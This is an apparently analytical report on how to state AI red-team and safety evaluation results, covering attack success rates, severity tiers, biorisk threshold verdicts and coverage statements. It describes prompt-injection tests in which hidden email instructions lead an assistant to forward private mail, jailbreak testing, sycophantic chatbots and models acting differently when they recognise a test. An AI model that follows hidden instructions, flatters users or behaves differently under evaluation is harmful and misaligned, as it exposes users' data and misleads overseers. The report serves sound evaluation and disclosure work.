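Given the margin of error, glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the risk. About 27% of people who saw the margin of error chose that interpretation, compared with 2% of those who didn't. Showing it helped a lot, but nearly three-quarters of the people who saw it still had the wrong idea.

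People who saw no margin couldn't know how precise the result was, so the right answer for them was "don't know", but only 5% chose it. Most apparently guessed instead. A developer who omits the interval from an attack success rate therefore can't assume that readers will suspend judgement.

Plain language about the overall certainty of the evidence helped somewhat. With it, the share of people who correctly judged that certainty rose from 21% to 37% in the United States. In Norway, the share rose from 42% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard medical wording had no clear benefit.

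Plain language and a margin of error did not work well together on this question. When the summary contained both, 28% of participants in the United States and 37% in Norway answered correctly. More people thought the evidence was "very unsure", which overstated the doubt. A writer who adds every available caveat may therefore make a reasonably good test look worthless.

Stating uncertainty can also reduce trust. In Norway, adding the margin of error to a summary that already described the certainty in words made people rate the information as less trustworthy. Holst and colleagues also cite an earlier pair of trials in which people tended to assume evidence was good unless told otherwise, and trusted it less when they learned it was weak. For a safety verdict, some loss of trust may be the right result, because a reader who trusts a test of 14 tasks less after seeing that its upper bound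 is 39% has understood it better.

These trials are indirect evidence about red-team reports. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and the researchers excluded a quarter of the US participants after assigning them to a version. Security engineers may do better with intervals, but Holst and colleagues found no credible evidence that the effects depended on education or skill with numbers, so a technical background may not help.

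### Whether numbers look more certain than they are

Critics of numeric scores argue that a figure such as 9.26% looks like a property of the model, even though a different attacker would have produced 56.87%. The trials that Holst and colleagues cite give this argument some support, because readers who see no warning tend to assume the evidence is strong.

Replacing the number with words does not solve the problem. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That phrase gives the direction of the change but not its size, so readers have to guess how large it is. Numbers also let outsiders check a developer's reasoning. Anyone can work out from Anthropic's published figures that successful attacks clustered in certain tasks, or that the ranking of two models depended on the attacker.

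The objection is right about some kinds of testing. Suppose three experts spend two weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards, adapting as they learn, and find a prompt that works on every harmful request. All their messages amount to one trial, so there is no useful rate to give. The report should instead state that skilled attackers found a general jailbreak in two weeks, and describe what it enabled.

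### What a red-team report should state

A red-team report should give the counts behind every percentage and specify the unit counted, such as attempts or tasks. "164 of 8,000 attempts" is harder to misread than "2.05%", and "18 of 40 tasks" measures something different that many buyers care about more. The report should also state who or what judged success and which safeguards were on.

Each rate needs an interval that allows for dependence between attempts. Treating the 8,000 coding attempts as independent gives a margin of only about 0.3 percentage points, which is too narrow. An interval based on the 40 tasks better reflects the uncertainty.

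A report should show the worst-scoring category next to the headline figure, since many readers will not look further. If it includes a composite score, it should also give the weights and the score for each category.

The attacker's budget covers the number of attempts, the time and money spent, the attacker's skill and tools, and what the attacker knew about the system. A reader can then judge whether the people likely to attack their own system have a larger or smaller budget.

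For the coding tests of Fable 5.1, a statement that follows these rules could read:

"With safeguards on, an automated attacker succeeded in 164 of 8,000 attempts, and at least once in 18 of 40 coding tasks. If these tasks are typical, attacks like these could succeed at least once in up to 59% of similar tasks within 200 attempts (95% upper bound). The attacker had practised on the same tasks against earlier models. A stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks. Coding was the weakest of the three areas tested this way."

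## Severity tiers in model cards and system cards

Developers often sort test results into ordered tiers, such as low, medium, high and critical, by setting thresholds on a scale. Suppose a firm calls attack success rates below 1% "low" and rates from 1% to 5% "medium". Systems with rates of 0.9% and 1.1% then get different labels, while systems with rates of 1.1% and 4.9% get the same one. A reader who sees only the tier can't tell how close the result was to a threshold.

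OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o, an older model, as "Medium". The system card reported that the model's speech tested as low risk and that its writing only "marginally" crossed from low to medium. Samadi (2026) discusses this case in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* and points out that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification.

Tiers also rank different things, and the same word can appear on several scales.

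| Kind of tier | What it ranks | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | A "critical" software flaw | How likely the harm is |
| Likelihood | How probable an event is | "Very unlikely" | How bad the event would be |
| Capability | What a model can do | "Can help a novice make a known weapon" | Whether anyone will try, and whether safeguards would stop them |
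| Risk | Likelihood and severity together | "Low risk" | Which of the two is low |

A single document may rate some risks by likelihood and others by expected harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes severe, undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "very unlikely" in one heading, and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" in another. Expected harm combines likelihood with severity, so a reader cannot tell from the two phrases which problem is worse.

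### Why a severity class is not a probability

Security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains the system and labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 or more "critical". The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do, but not how likely anyone is to try. FIRST's user guide warns that the base score measures severity rather than risk.

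The difference matters because attackers ignore most flaws. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky et al., 2020) found that attackers had exploited only about 5% of the vulnerabilities published over roughly a decade. FIRST therefore maintains a separate system, EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A flaw with a severity score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation may be less urgent than one with a severity score of 6.5 and a 60% chance.

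Since releasing CVSS version 4.0 in 2023, FIRST has asked people to show which inputs a score includes. "CVSS-B" means the score uses only the base metrics, while "CVSS-BT" means it also accounts for known attacks. AI developers could similarly write "severity: high, likelihood not assessed" instead of "high".

### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood tiers along one side and severity tiers along the other. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

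Suppose a risk matrix has two thresholds, a 50% yearly chance of the event and a £500,000 loss. A hazard is "high" if it exceeds both, "medium" if it exceeds only one, and "low" if it exceeds neither.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | £150,000 | Medium | £90,000 |
| B | 40% | £350,000 | Low | £140,000 |
| C | 15% | £600,000 | Medium | £90,000 |

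Hazard B has the highest expected loss but the lowest rating. The reversal happens because the likelier hazards do less damage. Cox showed that when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks probably fit that pattern, since chatbots often give slightly wrong answers but seldom contribute to a catastrophe.

Matrices with more rows and columns reduce the problem without removing it. Cox found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

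Expected loss isn't the only thing that matters. A company that could not survive a loss of £600,000 has good reason to worry more about hazard C than hazard B. People also use matrices because they have no reliable figures to multiply. But a tier chosen this way is a judgement about what matters to one organisation, so readers elsewhere need the likelihood and the severity separately, even if each is only a rough range.

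### From test results to a release decision

The companies that build the most capable models use capability tiers to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's framework, as Samadi describes it, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model has CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It has CB-2 capability if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

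Anthropic has to rely on proxies for these abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026, it had teams use the model to write reports on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September.
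- In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited research of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, then released the same underlying model in two forms. According to its announcement, everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

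The decision did not follow from any single score, as the card for Mythos 5.1 shows in more detail. That model exceeded benchmarks that Anthropic had set for its automated CB-2 tests. In one test, it designed and analysed RNA sequences better than at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants. But Anthropic regards such results as "necessary but insufficient" for CB-2.

The verdict rested on human judgement. Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, where 4 meant the insight of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also found that the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

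In another exercise, five teams, each with access to the model, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Since CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce expertise, this is some evidence that Mythos 5.1 was approaching the threshold. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario, but thought the specialists kept a modest advantage.

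Anthropic also restricted dual-use biology research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) for Mythos 5.1, as it had for Mythos 5, even though it had placed both models below the CB-2 threshold. The extra safeguards therefore did not require a model to cross that threshold.

### What outside reviewers objected to

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably remains below CB-2, but asks what result would have put it above. Without an answer, outsiders cannot check the decision. He also doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden advance before it happened, because each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last.

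*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the judgement on Mythos 5.1, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but calls the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of them found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third gave it a score of 0. With so few ratings, replacing one expert could change the overall result.

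The reviewers also question the RNA test, because the human participants' time was worth an estimated two to ten times as much as the computing the model received. A larger computing budget might have raised the model's score. Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological risk. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but its agreement with Anthropic covered AI research and development. A reader told only that "METR tested the model" might wrongly assume that the test included biology.

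*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that the way companies define biorisk thresholds favours a verdict of "not crossed", even if everyone acts in good faith. A company needs evidence about the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but it needs to find only one missing step to conclude that the model has not.

The essay proposes adding lower warning levels based on things a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes or how much an expert has to correct. For example, a level set at ten working days saved would have separated Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.2. Such a level would still depend on graders' estimates, and a developer might choose tasks that keep the number of days saved low. But if the developer set the level and chose the tasks in advance, outsiders could at least see when a model had passed it.

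Vague thresholds are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve AI companies with good practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Some vagueness may be unavoidable in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that dangerous biological capability is harder to observe and measure than dangerous hacking ability.

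### Why "below the threshold" works as a pass

A verdict that a model is below a threshold is binary, even when it comes at the end of a long report. It covers both harmless models and models just short of the threshold. Anthropic gave four models the same CB-2 verdict in 2026, but the evidence behind the verdict varied.

| Model | CB-2 verdict | What else Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Not crossed | A "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
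| Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed | Modest gains over Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | Only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed | 15 working days to reproduce its teams' reports, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |

In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic added that the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Someone who reads only the verdict "not crossed" is unlikely to infer this risk.

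The threshold can also change. The August risk report lists a change to Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing an older verdict with a newer one has to check that both used the same definition of the threshold.

A binary verdict still helps the developer decide whether a set of safeguards is mandatory. A hospital or a regulator wants to know how much the model helps and how quickly that help is growing. For them, the trend from 8.4 to 15 days is more informative than four identical verdicts.

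### Results before and after safeguards

Capability tiers usually describe a model without its safeguards, because someone who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards could use its full capabilities. Ordinary users get the model with its safeguards on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because neither can replace the other.

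They illustrated this with two models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so their knowledge was about equal. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability tier alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

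Showing only the result with safeguards can mislead too. Two models may both refuse 99% of dangerous requests, one because its safeguards are excellent and the other because its safeguards are adequate and it contains little relevant knowledge. If an attacker gets past the safeguards, the model with more of that knowledge can do far more harm.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Results obtained with the earlier safeguards no longer describe the product, even though the model's capability tier is the same. A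 verdict should therefore give a date for the safeguards as well as for the model.

### What a top safety grade permits

Some outside organisations grade models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, launched AILuminate in December 2024. It tested chatbots with hazardous prompts from 12 categories and gave each system one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". The launch grades describe 2024 models, so they are of little use to someone choosing a model now. A buyer who sees a newer grade should check which version of the benchmark produced it.

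In version 1.0, a system earned "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers broke the benchmark's rules. That threshold allows almost 1,000 such answers per million hazardous prompts. If the 12 categories are equal in size and all of those answers fall in one category, that category's failure rate could be almost 1.2%.

The next grade, "Very Good", was relative. It required fewer than half as many bad answers as a reference system based on small, openly available models. If the reference system failed 4% of the time, a "Very Good" system could fail almost 2% of the time. Relative grades help a buyer compare products, but they do not show how much risk remains unless the reader knows the reference rate. Their meaning also changes whenever the organisers choose a new reference system.

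### Experiments with graded alarms

Alarm designers have long hoped that extra tiers would show people which alerts deserve a quick response, so that frequent false alarms would not lead them to ignore real ones.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. While doing sums to order supplies, the students had to decide whether to repair containers that an automatic check had flagged. They had five seconds for each decision and no other information. Each of the three alarms flagged 68 out of 100 containers. Green meant the container was fine.

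| Alarm | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the binary one. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between alarms, though about 15 students per alarm may have been too few to detect a small difference.

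The students using the four-stage alarm treated yellow almost like green. Yet about six of the 34 yellow alerts were for containers that were faulty, and these made up roughly a fifth of all the faulty containers the alarm flagged.

Ignoring yellow was sensible under the rules of the experiment, because a missed fault and an unnecessary repair each cost two points. In general, acting on an alert pays if the chance that it is right exceeds:

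cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, people should act on an alert when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 9%, so they should act on a yellow alert that is right 18% of the time. A security team that wants its staff to investigate low-tier findings therefore has to tell them how harmful a miss would be.

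Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the four-stage alarm might have worked only because students treated it as a two-stage alarm, with the cut between yellow and amber. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) followed this up in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding a conservative binary alarm, which sounded only when the evidence was fairly strong. People using it missed fewer dangers than people using any of the other alarms, even though a conservative alarm itself fails to sound for more dangers. The most likely explanation is that people acted on the alarm more often because it was usually right.

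Pilots did not benefit from a third alert level either. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. They kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching for aircraft on a collision course. Some alerts had two levels, and others added an amber level for borderline cases.

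The extra level did not make the pilots better at spotting conflicts overall. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. When tracking was difficult, the third level also slowed their responses in the first experiment and made them less accurate in the second. Reading an extra level may take attention that a busy person doesn't have. But the samples were small, and Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier research in which graded alerts helped.

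The two lines of research seem to conflict on where to set a binary alarm's threshold. In the cockpit study, pilots did better with the lower threshold, whereas Zirk and colleagues found the fewest misses with the higher one. The share of false alarms may explain the difference. About 70% of the cockpit alerts were still correct at the lower threshold, compared with 43% for the binary alarm in the chemical plant. Lowering a threshold may help until most alerts are false, after which people stop acting on them.

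These results, like those from the flight simulator, apply more to someone working through a long list of scanner findings than to a buyer reading a system card. Extra tiers can reduce that person's wasted effort, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent misses.

### What readers understand by "very low"

Tiers are often labeled with words, and people attach very different numbers to the same words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent described asking colleagues what probability they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had written together. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

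Official definitions of "very unlikely" also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines it as a probability of 0–10%, while the US intelligence community's standard defines it as 5–20%. A reader who sees the phrase in an AI risk report could reasonably assume either range, and even a 5% chance of catastrophe would be alarming.

Wording can also change over time without showing how much the risk has changed. Anthropic called the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on that model's assessment. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called it "low, but still not negligible". The reader can tell that Anthropic's estimate rose, but not whether it went from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

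Readers can overestimate the risk behind a reassuring word. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told patients the risk of a side effect in either words or numbers. European guidance uses "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, but patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put their chance of getting it at about 18% on average. Those who got a number put it at about 2%, which was still too high but much closer to the true risk.

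The simplest remedy is to print the numerical range beside the word. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested this on the IPCC's probability terms in 24 countries. People who saw only the words gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the range brought estimates closer to the intended meaning in all the samples.

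A developer that cannot defend a single number for the chance of a catastrophe can still publish a wide range, such as "between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 a year", and explain that the range is a judgement. If it cannot rule out a chance as high as one in ten, it has no basis for calling the risk "very low".

### Writing the lowest tier

The lowest tier needs the most careful wording because readers are most likely to stop there. The students who ignored yellow alerts had at least learned how often those alerts were right. Most readers of a verdict don't have that figure, so its writer should supply it. For a scanner, that means having people inspect a sample of low-rated findings and publishing the share that turned out to be serious.

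Tiers, like scanner labels, need a separate value, such as "not assessed", for a missing or unfinished test. The verdict should also specify whether the tier describes severity, likelihood or capability, and where the next tier begins.

When the upper bound on a failure rate falls in a higher tier than the observed rate, the writer should use the higher tier or mention the conflict. The invented email assistant from the start of the report is a case in point. It leaked private mail in 6 of 400 attempts, and a verdict of "Risk: low" would conceal several things that the testers knew. If the firm's "low" tier ended at 2%, a better version would be:

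"We rate the likelihood that an attack like ours succeeds as borderline low. We observed a success rate of 1.5%, and our 'medium' tier begins at 2%. The 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the true rate may be medium. We rate the severity as high because a leaked email could contain passwords. These ratings assume that the user approves every request to send mail to a new address."

Finally, each tier should lead to a different action. "Low" might mean "install, but only on a machine that stores no passwords", or "install now and scan again in thirty days". If readers may do the same things after "low" as after "no findings", they have no reason to distinguish the two, and the writer should either merge them or attach a condition to "low".

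## Stating what was tested and what was not

A coverage statement describes what the testers did, what they left out and what risk therefore remains. The closest evidence on how readers interpret such statements comes from medicine, where researchers have compared ways of telling people that a test found nothing.

### How people read a clear medical result

Marteau, Senior and Sasieni (2001) compared explanations of a normal cervical smear in an experiment with 1,027 women. When the explanation said only that the result was "normal", 52% of the women understood that some risk of cancer remained. Adding a sentence that said the risk was low raised this to 70%, and adding numbers did not help further. *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* reports that almost a quarter of women thought their own normal result meant they definitely did not have cervical cancer.

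Rapid COVID-19 tests, which miss many infections, raised the same problem on a national scale. NIHR (2024), the UK's public funder of health research, describes an online experiment that Batteux and colleagues (2022) ran to inform the government's messages about negative results. They asked 1,200 UK adults to imagine receiving one of several messages and then choose what it meant. The correct answer was "most likely not infectious".

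| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "Your coronavirus test result is negative" | 54% |
| The same, plus the official wording: "It's likely you were not infectious when the test was done" | 71% |
| The same, plus "But there is still a chance you may be infectious" | 89% |
| The same, plus an infographic | 91% |

The official wording closely resembled the correct option, yet 29% of the people who read it answered wrongly. It mentioned only the good news, and adding a sentence with the bad news removed most of the errors. The figures may be higher than they would be in real life, because the wording was so close to the correct option and participants answered immediately after reading it.

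The infographic did not significantly improve understanding. It showed a test that misses half of all infections, but people who saw it rated such tests as more accurate than did people who read the same words without it. Batteux and colleagues suspect that numbers make a test look accurate, whatever the numbers are. A vendor that adds a chart to a verdict should therefore check whether the chart raises trust in the test without good reason.

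Reassuring text can also be worse than no text. In *How do the public interpret COVID-19 swab test results?*, Recchia, Schneider and Freeman (2020) told 1,744 UK adults about a man with a 50% chance of having COVID-19 based on his symptoms. They said that his laboratory test was either positive or negative, and added official wording from one of three countries, a modified version of the UK wording, or nothing. The UK wording did not mention that the test could be wrong, while New Zealand's explained this at length.

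The published version, *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, reports that 19.8% of people who read the UK wording were certain that John did or did not have the virus, compared with 11.8% of those who read no explanation and 5.8% of those who read New Zealand's wording. When John had tested negative, 17.4% of the UK group and 3.8% of the New Zealand group thought he definitely did not need to isolate.

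The wording had no significant effect on the average estimate. After a negative result, participants put John's chance of having the virus at 38% on average, well above the 24% that Recchia and colleagues cite as reasonable, but a minority took the result as final. Anyone who tests a verdict on readers should count those who think no risk remains, because the average estimate can be too high even when some readers make this mistake.

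### When better understanding does not change behaviour

In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, none of the messages about remaining risk changed how likely people said they were to keep their distance, wear a mask or take other precautions. Their answers had little room to rise, since England was in lockdown and the average was already 6.4 out of 7. But people who understood the remaining risk expected to follow the rules slightly less strictly than people who thought there was none. That comparison was not randomised, so it may reflect other differences between the two groups.

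Li, Kalra and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, studied intentions after Australia had lifted its isolation rules. They randomly assigned 226 adults to receive the manufacturer's accuracy figures, a plain-language page with figures from an independent study, or no accuracy information. The independent study had found that the test caught only 52% of infections.

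The plain-language page clearly helped people understand how often the test clears healthy people. Its effect on their understanding of how often the test catches infections, the figure that matters after a negative result, was weaker and could be due to chance. In a scenario with symptoms, infected dinner companions and a negative test, 63% of those who read the page would have isolated, compared with 49% of those given no information. With about 75 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from a 2-point fall to a 30-point rise.

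One result went the other way, in a scenario about a house guest with symptoms and a negative test. Only 53% of those who read the page would have avoided visiting vulnerable people, compared with 73% of those who had no information. Some may have thought avoiding visits was unnecessary because they planned to stay at home anyway. Li and colleagues also compared many behaviours, so we would expect a few differences in either direction by chance.

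Evidence from real patients is also mixed. Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp (2001) reviewed the effects of missed cases in screening and found little direct evidence that a clear result makes people careless, but they did find reports of women who delayed further investigation of a breast lump after a negative result. In one study, cancer had spread to the lymph nodes more often when a negative mammogram had delayed the biopsy, but another study found no difference in outcome.

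False reassurance also depends on what people are allowed to do after a clear result. *Sense and sensitivity*, an ethical analysis of inaccurate COVID-19 tests, argues against letting people skip precautions because of a negative result from a test that misses many infections. The same applies to a company that runs unscanned skills in a sandbox but gives skills that pass a scan full access to its files. If the scanner misses many malicious skills, the company should keep running the ones that pass in the sandbox, even if its staff understand the scanner's limits well.

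### Disclaimers and warning labels on AI systems

Two experiments from 2026 examined warnings like the common "AI can make mistakes" line in AI products. In the stronger one, the warnings changed opinions more than decisions.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

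- The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- A more explicit one warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The strongest one added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. They did not measurably reduce people's belief that they were in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

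The study was large and randomised, and the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, but its finding about influence is less certain than the title suggests. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. For both explicit banners, the 95% interval for people's belief that they were right included reductions of about 0.2, so the study could have missed a small but useful effect. Every participant also talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much influence the chatbot had for a label to remove.

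Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that disclaimers can make people overconfident. In this study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Todkar also varied whether the text used persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend".

The evidence for overconfidence is weak because it comes from open-ended answers, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. That measure is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.23 to 3.40 given by people who saw one. The study had only about 16 ratings for each of its 24 combinations of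 conditions, and most participants were highly educated. It is plausible that a disclaimer can work as a sign of honesty, but the idea needs a better test.

A generic disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is true of every product, whether testers found 100 faults or none, so it cannot help a reader choose between two products or decide what to check. A specific statement of remaining risk depends on what happened in the test. After reading "We did not test attachments," a law firm that receives contracts by email knows to test attachment handling itself or switch it off.

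The medical experiments do not prove that specific statements work better, because the sentence that helped most in the COVID-19 experiment would fit any negative result. It probably helped because it corrected people's exact mistake at the moment they read the result. In both the medical and the AI experiments, text changed beliefs more easily than behaviour.

### What a coverage statement should contain

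A coverage statement starts by naming the item tested and its version. For an AI product, the item includes the model and its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. An email assistant that asks before sending mail is a different item from the same assistant with that check switched off.

**The claim should be narrow enough for a test to contradict it.** *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It treats a broad claim, such as that a system is "acceptably safe" for summarising documents, as a placeholder for more specific ones. It also allows comparative claims, such as that a system is at least as safe as its previous version. A comparative claim helps an existing customer, but a new customer also needs to know how safe the previous version was.

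The statement should then describe the tests and give the counts, along with the format of the questions. OpenAI tested its older models o1 and o3 on a set of virology problems with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. The test's makers later required the models to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show how an easier format can hide progress. OpenAI named the format, but readers could not have known how it affected the scores.

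The statement should also describe the attacker the testers assumed and that attacker's budget, as a red-team report does. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a system's failures or abilities "elicitation", and the AI4I results showed that a clean result after little elicitation is weak evidence.

No list of untested conditions can be complete, so the writer should include the gaps that a reasonable buyer would otherwise assume the test had covered, starting with the one most likely to matter. For an email assistant, the list should mention untested attachments before untested rare file formats. It should also separate tests that nobody attempted from tests that failed to run, since a buyer can ask the firm to repeat the latter.

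Known error rates and an upper bound on residual risk, calculated as described earlier, come next. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that the residual risk field must contain either an upper bound or an explicit statement that the evaluator has no estimate. A blank would let the reader assume that the risk is zero.

If the model may have recognised the test, the claim should be weaker. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour differs between test conditions and conditions that resemble real use. The evaluator would weaken the claim accordingly and state the direction and approximate size of the change. The paper also proposes measuring each kind of behaviour separately, because a model might refuse dangerous requests the same way in both conditions but report its own mistakes differently.

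The last fields are the date and the changes that would void the result. Voiding every result after every update would be impractical, since some products change weekly. Srivastava suggests deciding in advance how much each piece of evidence depends on each part of the system.

| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Void |
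| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody should use the evidence for new decisions until the testers repeat the test. Srivastava offers these settings as illustrations, and nobody has yet shown that they lead to better decisions. The settings also do not account for many small patches that add up to a large change, so a statement also needs an expiry date.

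### Rewriting "no issues found"

Suppose the developer of the invented email assistant fixes the leaks and releases version 2.4. The testing firm writes 300 new emails with hidden instructions, and none of them works. The firm could report "no issues found", or it could write two sentences:

"On 4 December 2026 we sent version 2.4 of the assistant 300 English emails with hidden instructions. None made it forward private mail, but up to about 1 in 100 such attacks could still succeed. We did not test attachments, other languages or attackers who adapt, so this result is not a reason to let the assistant open files from strangers."

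The full version gives the evidence behind those sentences.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Email assistant 2.4 with its standard settings. It can read and send mail from one mailbox and has no other tools. |
| Claim | Instructions hidden in the text of English emails make the assistant forward private mail in no more than 2% of attempts. We set this limit before testing. |
| Tests and counts | 300 attempts, each with a separately written email. None succeeded. Our testers approved every request to confirm a message. |
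| Attacker assumed | A stranger who knows how such assistants work in general, sends one email and cannot see the assistant's response. |
| Effort to cause failures | Two testers spent five days writing the emails. They did not revise emails that failed or use an automated attacker. |
| Not tested | Attachments, attackers who adapt, other languages, calendar invitations, and several emails that work together. |
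| Known error rates | A program searched outgoing mail for leaks. It caught 48 of the 50 leaks we planted to check it. |
| Upper bound | 1.0% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence, after adjusting for leaks the program may miss. In 1,000 such attacks, about 10 could succeed. We have no estimate for other kinds of attack. |
| Date | 4 December 2026. |
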